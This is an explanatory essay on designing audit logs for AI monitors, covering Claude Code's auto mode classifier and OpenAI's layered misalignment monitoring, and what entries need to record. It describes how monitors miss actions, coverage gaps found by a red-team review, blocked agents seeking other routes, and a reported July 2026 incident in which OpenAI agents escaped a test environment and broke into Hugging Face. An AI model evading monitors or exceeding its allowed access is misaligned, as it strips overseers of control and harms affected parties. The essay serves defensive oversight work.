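# Audit logs for AI monitors: recording what was seen, decided and done while protecting private content

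## What a log of interventions has to answer

An AI monitor is a system that checks what a person or an AI model writes or does and can trigger a response when it finds a problem. Some monitors screen chat messages for requests that break a provider's rules. Others check the actions of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands on a computer) and can block individual commands before they run. Both kinds make decisions that people used to make, and they get some of them wrong. An audit log is a protected record that lets other people check those decisions later, such as a user who thinks a block was unfair or an investigator who wants to know why nothing stopped a harmful command.

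Recording enough to judge a block without archiving everything people typed is much harder than simply noting that the block occurred.

### Basic terms

A monitor may be a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a language model with written instructions, or a set of rules. The evaluated unit is the piece of activity that receives one verdict. It can be a message, a tool call (one request by an agent to use a tool, such as running a command) or a whole session. The choice of unit affects every later count. If an agent joins four commands into one line and the monitor judges the line as a whole, the log should show one unit and one verdict.

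A verdict is the score, label or decision that the monitor outputs for one unit, with any stated reason. An intervention is what the system does because of a verdict, such as warning, blocking, pausing or escalating to a person. The two need separate entries because either can occur without the other. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a safety check can time out, and the software then denies the action without a verdict. If the user changes the permission settings while a check is pending, the software may discard the verdict. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes describes both cases. A log with a single field for "blocked" would misreport them.

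An override is a person's decision that reverses, bypasses or pre-empts an intervention. A user reverses a block by allowing the command afterwards, and bypasses the monitor's interventions by switching it off for a session. Someone pre-empts a block by writing a standing rule that exempts a type of command. Pre-emption is harder to notice afterwards because the block never happens, and the log has no trace of a human decision unless it records the rule.

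### Claude Code's auto mode

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a second model, a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that match an allow rule run at once. The built-in rules cover tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add their own. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, since the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents (further agents that take on part of the job).

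The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' output, which the software removes. Anthropic says this stops the agent from talking the classifier into an approval and keeps hostile text in files or web pages from reaching it. However, the classifier then lacks facts the agent had. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or made it up.

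Each check begins with a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, a second stage examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. An action can therefore have two verdicts, and if the second stage clears the flag, there is no intervention.

After a block, the agent receives a denial with a reason and continues, ideally by a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the original design, an unattended run ended at that point, but according to the current documentation, the action fails and the run continues.

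The classifier's input has also changed. In requests that Claude Code itself sends, Anthropic now includes the project's file of standing instructions and, before commands that would discard uncommitted work, a report on whether such work exists. Read-only lookups no longer appear. On many connections, Anthropic's servers do the checking instead, as part of the session's ordinary model requests. Someone who read a recent log entry with only the original description could easily misunderstand what input the monitor received.

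Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on March 24, and it became generally available on July 10. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic cited its own study, in which the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than human reviewers did, though it missed some. An October 22 update said that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the next week.

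From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider when someone works in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. It still starts in manual mode for organisations that have applied the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for unattended runs unless someone chooses otherwise. For a developer who has never opened the settings, a monitor probably now makes most of these decisions.

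### The running example: a branch clean-up

The following session is invented, but it adapts an incident that Anthropic published from its internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, stored on the developer's own computer (a local branch) or on a server that colleagues share (a remote branch).

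In the invented version, a developer types, "Clean up old branches before Priya's last day on Friday." The agent fetches a list of the remote branches, with the author and date of the latest change to each, then issues one command to delete nine of them, two of which have a client's name in their titles. The monitor blocks the command for the reasons Anthropic gives in the real case: the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. Claude Code notifies the developer, who opens the list of recently blocked actions and allows the command once. The agent tries again and deletes the nine branches from the server.

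### Four questions about one block

The log has to show what the monitor saw. In this case, the monitor saw the developer's sentence and the delete command with its nine branch names, but not the list of authors and dates, because that was a tool result. A reviewer who reads the full session and assumes the monitor saw all of it will judge the verdict on the wrong evidence.

The same question applies to actions that never reached the monitor. The version-control program Git can delete remote branches with its "push" command, so a user's rule allowing every command that begins with "git push" would probably have let the deletion run unchecked. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that narrow allow rules can let a destructive argument through this way.

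To show how the monitor reached a decision, the log has to record the model, the version of the rules, the stage at which the monitor decided and the rule that matched. It also has to record whether the monitor reached a verdict at all, because an engineer can learn about the network or the server from a block that followed a check that failed to complete, but very little about the command.

The log has to record what the system did. Here, it stopped the command, returned a reason to the agent and notified the developer. The log also has to record what the agent did next, because a blocked agent looks for another way to finish its task. If the agent had deleted the same branches through the hosting service's web interface a minute later, the block would not have protected them.

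A log has to record how people responded to an intervention. Here, the developer allowed one retry. The log should link her decision to that command and show that she did not create a standing exemption, though no log can prove that she read the nine names before she clicked.

A bare entry such as "deletion blocked, then allowed" doesn't show whether the monitor was right to block the deletion. Either the monitor misread a legitimate request and the developer corrected it, or the monitor was right and the developer allowed the deletion anyway. Anyone who counts the monitor's errors has to count the first case as an error and the second as a correct block.

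### Why debugging traces and usage statistics fall short

A debugging trace is meant to help a programmer find a fault, and it is a poor substitute for an audit log. Claude Code writes a trace to a file if the user starts the session with a particular option, and Anthropic suggests searching that file to find out which model the classifier ran on. An auditor would want that detail too, but cannot rely on the user having switched the option on. Traces also do not always end up where an investigator could find them. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), in November Claude Code stopped uploading the debug log at the end of sessions on machines that customers run themselves, so the log of a failed session now stays on that machine unless a setting removes it.

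Usage statistics have the coverage that a trace lacks, but almost none of its detail. Anthropic reports that since mid-May about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a classifier denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The figure alone doesn't show that, because a monitor that blocked harmless commands at random in one session out of ten would produce the same number.

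An audit log needs an entry for every event within its stated scope, a format that stays readable over time, and protection from the people and systems whose conduct it records. It can still share identifiers with other records. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic added a request number to the responses of its gateway, a server through which an organisation can route its developers' traffic, so that an entry in the usage telemetry can be matched to one in the gateway's audit log.

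Complete logging costs money. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients to argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. They recommend choosing a level of detail and monitoring more heavily where the stakes are high. They don't estimate the cost of storage, and their argument applies less to interventions than to agent activity in general. If nine sessions in ten contain no denial, recording every denial in full adds fairly little to the log. Most of the volume comes from actions the monitor allowed, and it may be necessary to keep only a sample of those.

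### Who reads the log

Five groups of people have reason to consult such a log, and the same blocked command raises a different question for each.

| Reader | Question about the branch deletion | Details that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the monitor | Did the check work as designed? | Model and rule versions, stage reached, matched rule, delay, any failed check |
| Incident investigator | How did the branches come to disappear? | Exact command, order and time of events, identity of the person who allowed it |
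| Affected user | Why did the software stop this, and what can I do? | The blocked command, the name of the rule, a way to object or retry |
| Evaluator | How often is the monitor wrong? | Many cases, including allowed actions, selected in a known way, with enough context to judge each |
| Regulator | Does the company keep the records that the law requires? | Coverage, retention periods, a list of who had access, totals, a few cases to test |

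Claude Code's list of blocked commands works fairly well for the affected user, the developer. According to Anthropic, she can read the blocked command, mark it for a retry and see the name of the matched rule in brackets, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". In most sessions she sees that name instead of a written explanation, which may be enough because she knows what she asked for. An evaluator with only the name cannot tell whether the block was correct. The engineer could not rely on the list either, since it omits actions that Claude Code denied because the classifier produced no verdict.

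The person at the keyboard may also not be the one harmed. If some of the nine branches held Priya's unfinished work, she has a strong interest in knowing who deleted them and with whose permission, but she took no part in the session and received no notice. Those details are also information about her colleague.

### The conflict between explanation and privacy

Many of the details in the table, such as a model version, a rule name or a delay in milliseconds, are harmless by themselves, but disputes about a verdict seldom depend on them. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. A reviewer needs the user's words to check that kind of judgement. In the branch session, those words mention a colleague's departure,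 which the rest of the company may not know about yet. The branch names are the best evidence of what the command would destroy, and two of them identify a client.

The bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's article faces the same difficulty with more at stake. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a human reviewer has to determine whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. The reviewer probably cannot do that without seeing the applicant's personal details.

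Anthropic's own tools differ in whether they expose the content that triggered an intervention. An option that Anthropic added to its gateway on October 30, 2026 logs which filter fired in an Amazon Bedrock guardrail (a content filter on Amazon's model-hosting service), but omits the text that set it off. An administrator can see from this log that a filter fired forty times in a day, but not whether any of those were correct. Claude Code lets an organisation attach a script to denied actions, and the script receives the exact input of each denied call. If the script saves that input, it also saves any client names or passwords in it.

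Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the log's format should specify from the start what is recorded, who may read it and how long it is kept. The timing matters because a logged password has usually been copied to backups and other systems, and deleting the original entry does not delete those copies.

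## Recording what the monitor saw

Designing a log format starts with deciding what one entry describes. Auto mode's classifier evaluates one tool call at a time, so its log would naturally have one entry per tool call. Other monitors evaluate a phrase, a message or everything an agent has done since it started.

### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
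| Text span (a phrase or a few lines) | The exact words that set off the monitor, such as a client's name in a branch title | The purpose of the surrounding text |
| Message | Everything a person or agent wrote at one time | Actions, and requests spread over several messages |
| Tool call | One act, with its target and its settings | Harm that builds up over several acceptable acts |
| Session | The outcome that a series of steps leads to | The step that caused the verdict, unless the log also names it |

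In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for focusing on the tool call, which they define as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including harmless lookups as well as deletions. They choose this point because the exact operation is known, and the system can still check whether the person behind the agent authorised it and can still refuse.

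OpenAI found that checking single actions was not enough for agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of such a model, in which each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the agent's whole series of steps. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

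The log entry for a session that is still running should give the last step the monitor read as well as the session's number, for instance "session 77, up to step 212". The number alone doesn't show how much of the session the monitor had read, and a later verdict may differ simply because it covers more steps.

The choice to count commands or sessions also affects how accurate a monitor appears. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless command in 250, and a typical session contains 50 harmless commands. If the errors are independent, about 18% of sessions will contain at least one wrong block, even though the monitor blocks only 0.4% of harmless commands.

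### Identifiers and links

Every unit needs its own identifier, even when two units have the same text. In the branch session, the agent issued the same delete command twice. If the log identified commands by their wording, the two would look like a single command that the monitor blocked but that also ran.

The session has seven items: the developer's message (1), the lookup of remote branches (2), the list it returned (3), the delete command (4), the denial (5), the developer's permission (6) and the second delete command (7). The log entries for the two delete commands could begin like this.

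| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | U-481 | U-484 |
| Type of unit | Tool call | Tool call |
| Session | 77 | 77 |
| Parent session | None; a person started it | None; a person started it |
| Position in session | 4 | 7 |
| Time of request | 14:02:11.300 | 14:03:44.150 |
| Related unit | None | Retry of U-481 |

The log needs both position and time because the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the gap between two commands. Position numbers show the order within a session, but not between two subagents that work in parallel. For those, the log should also record the parent session's position when each subagent started and finished.

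Subagents also make it harder to tell what a person asked for. Anthropic explains that the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message inside a subagent's session, so every task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore runs its classifier when the main agent delegates a task and again when the subagent returns. The second check covers all the subagent's actions and can add a warning, but it does not discard the results.

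An investigator could be misled in the same way. If the main agent had told a subagent to "delete these nine remote branches", the subagent's session would appear to show a user asking for exactly what happened. To prevent this, the log should record whether a person, an agent or software wrote each message, and link the subagent's session to the one containing the developer's much vaguer sentence.

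Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the links that record who passed authority to whom from those that record where content came from. Here, authority passed from the developer through the main agent to the subagent, while the branch names came from the server. A log with only the authority links could show that an authorised subagent issued a command, but not that the command's target came from a hostile web page.

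### The monitor's view

The monitor's view is the exact input it received. In auto mode's original design, the view for the first delete command contained the developer's sentence (item 1), the lookup (item 2) and the delete command (item 4). Claude Code left out the list of authors and dates that the lookup returned (item 3).

Suppose the list showed that nobody had touched the nine branches for two years. A reviewer who reads the full session will probably think the block was overcautious. But the classifier received only a vague request, a lookup without its result and an irreversible command, and the block was reasonable on that evidence. An engineer should change the classifier's instructions or the model if it misread the evidence, and should consider changing what it is shown if it lacked a fact. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs both the full session and a record of which parts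 the classifier received.

A monitor's errors depend as much on what it sees as on its instructions. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tools' output to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the state of the repository (the project's stored files and history) and whether outsiders can see it. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added new rules on handling data, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

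A view can differ from the full session in several ways, and each needs its own record.

A software filter may remove items before the monitor sees them. The log should give the filter's version and the identifiers of the items it removed, and show when it removed only part of an item. Auto mode, for example, strips the description that the agent attaches to a tool call and keeps the part that will run.

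Software may also cut a long session to fit the model's input limit. Suppose the developer had begun with "never touch the branches on the server" and the software kept only the latest hundred items. If the classifier then allowed the deletion, it would have done so without receiving her instruction. The log should record the first and last items the software kept and any gap between them.

A summary may replace older messages and lose conditions they contained. For example, "delete the old branches if Priya agrees" can become "the user wants the old branches deleted". The log should record the summary as a separate item, with links to the messages it replaced and the name of the model that wrote it.

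Software may add to the monitor's input material from outside the conversation, such as stored notes or a project's file of standing instructions. The log needs to include the version the monitor received, not just the file name, because someone may edit the file before an investigator opens it.

The simplest way to record what the monitor saw is to save the whole input at every check, but this saves the same text many times. If a session grows by one item per check and each check covers everything so far, 200 checks produce 1 + 2 + ... + 200 = 20,100 saved items, although only 200 are different. It takes less space to keep each item once in the content store, a separate and more restricted store for text and files. The audit log then holds an ordered list of item identifiers and the version of the software that assembled them. It should also hold a fingerprint of the exact input, so that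 an investigator who rebuilds the input can check that it matches the original.

Each monitor needs its own record of what it saw. Auto mode includes a second monitor, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe, that scans tool output for text that tries to take control of the agent. The probe therefore saw the list of branches and authors, but the classifier did not, so a single record would be wrong for one of them.

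### State versions and late verdicts

The content a monitor is checking can change before the verdict returns. In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks email drafts for confidential information. The email editor submits revision 41 of a draft, and the verdict returns 900 milliseconds later. By then the writer has kept typing and the draft is at revision 43.

Suppose the monitor found a client's name at characters 120 to 131 of revision 41. In revision 42 the writer added a sentence at the top, and in revision 43 she deleted the name. If the editor then applies the verdict unchanged, it will underline unrelated words and warn her about a name that is no longer there.

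The opposite case is worse. Suppose the monitor approved a harmless revision 41, but the writer then pasted a password into revision 43. If the editor now sends the draft, it sends text that no monitor has checked. A log that reads "checked, approved, sent" would not show that the revision sent was different from the one approved.

The log entry should contain the revision the monitor checked, the one that existed when the verdict arrived and the one the system acted on. It should also show whether the system applied the verdict, discarded it or ran a new check.

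An approval of revision 41 should cover only revision 41. If the text has since reached revision 43, the editor can send revision 41 or check revision 43 first. If the text changes but the flagged words remain, the editor can keep the warning and move it to their new position. If the flagged words have changed, the editor should drop the warning and check again. A block should probably stay in force while the new check runs, since a short delay does less harm than a leaked password.

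Checking again after every change doesn't solve the problem. Two changes in 900 milliseconds is one every 450 milliseconds on average, so while the writer types at that speed, every verdict is out of date before it arrives. The editor can avoid this by freezing the draft when the writer presses "send", then checking and sending that frozen revision. Security engineers call relying on an out-of-date check a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

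An agent's surroundings can change in the same way, but they rarely have one revision number. For example, auto mode's classifier receives a report on uncommitted work, and Anthropic also has it check whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The report and the check each describe the surroundings at a single moment. If the developer edits another file after Git produces the report but before the command runs, the command may destroy work the classifier couldn't have known about.

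The log should keep these facts as the monitor received them, with the time the software collected each one. An auditor cannot safely look them up later, because they may have changed. For example, if code is transferred to a private repository and the owner makes that repository public the next month, an ordinary transfer will look like a leak that the monitor approved.

About a minute and a half passed between the two attempts to delete the branches. Priya could have added new work to one of them in that time without changing its name. To detect this, the log should record which commit (a saved version of the project) each branch pointed to when the first attempt was blocked and again at the second. If the commit has changed, the software should ask the developer again. Git can also be told to delete a branch only if it still points to the expected commit. The classifier did not receive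 these commit numbers, so the log should store them separately from the input it did receive.

### Recording what the monitor did not check

If a log has no verdict for a command, the monitor may have been off, a rule may have exempted the command, the check may have failed, or the command may never have run. Each unit therefore needs a coverage status, even if the entry contains little else. Useful values are "checked", "allowed by rule", "outside the monitor's scope", "not selected for checking", "timed out" and "monitor off".

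When a rule allows a command, the log entry should name that rule, because the settings file can list rules that were not in force at the time. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for permission. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python command, but leaves them in the file, and they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. An investigator who had only the file might conclude that a Python command had skipped the classifier when the classifier had checked it.

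Whole sessions can also go unchecked. According to the same report, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. One log entry can cover an unchecked period if it records the first and last positions and who chose the mode.

With these statuses, a reader can calculate coverage, but the result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a day. Rules allow 700 of them, the software submits the other 300 to the classifier, and six of those checks time out. The classifier has returned a result for 29.4% of all tool calls and 98% of those submitted to it. Either percentage could be reported as coverage, so readers need to know the denominator. The total should come from the software that runs the tool calls, because a crashed monitor cannot count the calls it missed.

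### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use, and its design differs from auto mode's in almost every respect. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor received everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). At the time, the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI also ran other monitors over each session, some on older models.

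With this design, a reviewer who reads what the agent saw is also reading what the monitor saw. The design has the disadvantages that Anthropic tried to avoid, since a persuasive excuse from the agent or a hostile web page can reach the monitor too. The monitor also sees every private file that the agent opened.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current system, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that process the numbers inside a model as it produces text. They run at every token (a word or part of a word), according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second layer is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The third is an investigating agent that can read the monitored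 agent's earlier history and run code to examine evidence. For sensitive work, the fourth layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account.

One incident can therefore produce verdicts on a token, a stretch of conversation and a whole history, each based on a different view. The fourth layer's view includes network records that the agent may never have seen. The probes' view is not text, so an investigator would probably need the same model and input to reproduce it. A log for such a system needs a separate entry for each layer, with links between the entries.

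Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that these checks run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The agent may have run several commands by the end of a turn, so the log entry should record the last action the monitor read and any action the agent took before the verdict arrived.

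Where the probes do run, OpenAI still sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that passes, to look for problems the probes missed. For the other 95%, the log should record "passed the probe, not selected", so nobody mistakes a missing review for a lost record. Cost is one reason to filter this way. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

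In March, OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) provided an outside estimate in the autumn. It describes a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined the system as it stood on and before July 21, with access to OpenAI's code and staff.

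CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models that match or exceed GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure of 99.2% for internal Codex traffic alone.

Much of the difference comes from the denominator, because Codex is only one of the ways agents run inside OpenAI. Even for coding, the outside estimate of the uncovered share is about eight times the one OpenAI gave in March, though the two figures may count different traffic. Traffic counted as "eligible" may also go unmonitored, because a check on it can fail.

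The gap outside coding had consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not activated its misalignment monitors. The lack of alerts from those runs was therefore not evidence that the agents were behaving well.

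OpenAI has since required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of its Astra model with tools. By the end of October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Anyone comparing alerts from June and October therefore needs to know which models and kinds of work the monitors covered in each month.

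## Recording how the monitor decided

A monitor can reach different verdicts on the same input if someone changes its model, instructions or settings. Suppose the email monitor scores a draft 0.83 for confidential content, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software blocks any draft that scores 0.80 or more, so it blocks this one. After complaints about false alarms, an administrator raises the threshold to 0.85. The next month the same text gets the same score, and the software sends it. If the log holds only the score, a reviewer can't tell from it why the software treated the two drafts differently.

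### What can change a verdict

Sampling settings need a version, as the threshold does. A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every candidate and picking one. The temperature controls how random that choice is, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

| Component | What to record | How a change could affect the branch deletion |
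|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot (a fixed release) | A newer model reads "clean up" as permission to delete |
| Prompt template | Full text for each stage | A new instruction tells the model to block when in doubt |
| Policy text | Built-in rules in force at the time | A release adds an exception for inactive branches |
| User and administrator rules | The combined list and the source of each rule | The developer exempts this repository |
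| Threshold | The number, and whether an equal score counts | A higher threshold lets a borderline command through |
| Preprocessing code | Version of the software that prepares the input | A new version adds the age of each branch |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and output limit | A random choice tips a close decision |

Rewording a prompt can change a model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, then asked again with an equivalent prompt. The majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so a monitor that mostly sees clear cases would probably change its verdicts less often.

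*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether four fairly small models would refuse requests and found that sampling settings had a large effect. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew a refusal under some seeds and temperatures but not others. A single run agreed with the overall result of many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

The rules in force may come from several places. Claude Code's auto mode combines an organisation's rules with each developer's own, and Anthropic warns that a developer's allow rule can override some of the organisation's block rules. An investigator who had only the organisation's settings would expect the classifier to have blocked a command that it correctly allowed. Claude Code has a command that prints the combined rules, and the log should refer to a saved copy of that output.

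### Why a name is not a version

A product name such as "auto mode" covers every revision of the product. Many providers also offer an alias ending in "latest", which they redirect to a newer model when they release one, so the model can change while the customer's settings file stays the same. The log should therefore record both the name the software requested and the snapshot named in the server's response.

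Rules can have aliases too. A user who adds rules to auto mode can keep the built-in ones by including the entry "$defaults", which Claude Code replaces with the rules Anthropic ships in that release. Identical settings files can therefore produce different rules across releases. Claude Code's setup command makes this harder to follow, because it writes out the list of trusted systems in full but normally keeps "$defaults" in the lists of rules it adds to. An upgrade may therefore change the rules but not the list of trusted systems.

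The log may need more than an exact model name. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) has performed differently at different hosting companies. Possible causes include the prompt template, the serving software and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Where possible, the log should also name the host and the numerical precision.

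To save space, the software can list the monitor's components once in a file called a manifest and put a short configuration identifier, such as C-19, in each log entry. Any change to a component produces a new manifest and a new identifier. The organisation has to keep each manifest for as long as any entry refers to it.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for policies. The prototype describes each policy by a name, a version and a SHA-256 fingerprint of the exact source text. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing one letter of the file produces a different code. The prototype evaluates requests with the same text it fingerprinted, so nobody can attach one policy's label to another's rules by mistake. A fingerprint of the whole manifest would extend the method to the model, prompt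 and threshold.

A fingerprint doesn't prove that the named model ran. Beshane's prototype doesn't check the model name it receives from the calling software, so a fault in that software could put the wrong name in the log. An auditor who doubts the name needs separate evidence, such as the hosting company's request records.

### What to store of the output

The entries for the blocked delete command and the email draft could continue as follows.

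| Field | Delete command U-481 | Email draft, revision 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | C-19 | E-7 |
| Raw score | None saved | 0.8312 |
| Threshold | None | 0.80, equal scores count |
| Label | Block | Block |
| Rule matched | Git Destructive | Client names |
| Stage results | Filter: flagged; reasoning stage: block | Single stage: block |
| Latency | 0.4 s; 2.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Error | None | None |
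| Written reason | Stored separately as R-481 | None |

The raw score is the number the monitor produced before the software applied the threshold. The log should keep several decimal places, because if the threshold for blocking is 0.80, a score of 0.7996 saved as 0.80 looks high enough to block. Saved scores also let an evaluator compare thresholds later. A model that answers only yes or no still calculates a probability for each word, which the designer can save as the score if the host makes it available.

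If a check fails, the score should stay empty. Software that fills the gap with a zero makes a failed check look like a confident finding that the content was harmless. The error field should also give the cause, so that an engineer knows where to look for the fault. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier can fail to give a verdict because a separate safety check refused the classifier's request, or because Claude Code could not parse the response.

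The log should record the latency of each stage, because this helps explain why a verdict arrived late. A sudden change in latency can also be an early sign that the host has altered its hardware or software.

Anthropic's own tests of auto mode show why each stage's result matters. On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also cleared some actions the filter had correctly flagged. On 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%.

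The extra ten percentage points are actions that the filter flagged and the reasoning stage then released. They make up about three in five misses, although 52 actions are too few for a precise figure. An engineer would need to adjust the reasoning stage's instructions to catch those actions, and the filter's to catch the rest. If the log recorded only the final verdict, the engineer could not tell which stage had missed each action.

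The field for the matched rule should list every rule that matched, including any exception that overrode a block. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explained denials made by separate rule systems, such as access-control software and US benefit rules. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing because its assets exceeded $100,000 and also because it owned a suitable home. A model writing for the audit log mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still have been refused because of the home.

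In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V studied, when a denial had several independent reasons, correcting one of them almost never reversed it. Asking the models to list every rule helped, but software that evaluates rules one by one can save the complete list without a model.

Matched rules are harder to record in auto mode. Its classifier is a language model that applies rules written in prose, so a list of matches would also be model output. The delete command could plausibly break both a rule against irreversible loss and a rule against changing shared resources that the agent did not create. If the log lists only the first rule and an engineer writes an exception for it, the classifier may keep blocking the command because of the second.

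### Comparing scores between versions

The scale of a monitor's scores depends on how the developers built and trained the model, so a score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance that the content breaks the rules. The same score may mean something different in a new version of the model.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a reply with stored reference points for safe and harmful content. It divides each similarity by a constant, set to 0.2 in the paper, before converting the result into a probability. In a simplified version with one reference point of each kind, doubling the constant would lower a score of 0.83 to about 0.69. The reply would then fall below a threshold of 0.80 and pass, even though its similarities to the reference points had not changed. The ranking of replies would stay the same, so an engineer could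 restore the old behaviour by moving the threshold.

Moving the threshold does not help when two models rank the same items differently. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a model that outputs a label directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. With each model's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items, the direct model caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning model's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so barely separate borderline cases.

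Charts of scores over time should mark each configuration change. If the average score falls from 0.3 to 0.2 on the day the monitor's model changes, users may not have changed their behaviour. Running both versions on the same inputs before the switch would show how much of the fall comes from the model.

### Three ways to check a past verdict

An investigator can read back the recorded verdict, recompute the decision from the score and the rule, or run the model again.

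Reading back a log entry shows what the software recorded. This requires no model, but it cannot show whether the software applied its own settings correctly. Some systems that appear to repeat a decision only read it back. For example, if someone sends Beshane's prototype an identical request under the same identifier, it returns the original decision without recording a second one. The matching answer confirms what was recorded but gives no new evidence about the decision.

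An auditor can recompute the decision by applying the recorded rule to the recorded score. The email draft scored 0.8312 against a threshold of 0.80, so the monitor should have blocked it. If the logged decision is "allowed", the software has a fault, a person overrode the block, or someone altered the entry. The auditor can test thousands of entries this way without reading any private text. For a monitor that saves no score, such as auto mode, the auditor can still check that every flagged action has either a result from the reasoning stage or an error.

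Rerunning the model checks the score itself, but it requires the exact input, the full configuration and a working copy of the model. It also exposes the private content to another round of processing. The new score may differ from the original even when nothing is wrong.

### Why a rerun can differ at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, its output can vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. If the computer adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

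A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a server can produce the same result every time for a given batch but a different result when the request is in another batch. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because it controls only the random choices. Willison (2025) quotes research by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which concluded that varying server load is the main reason hosted models give inconsistent output.

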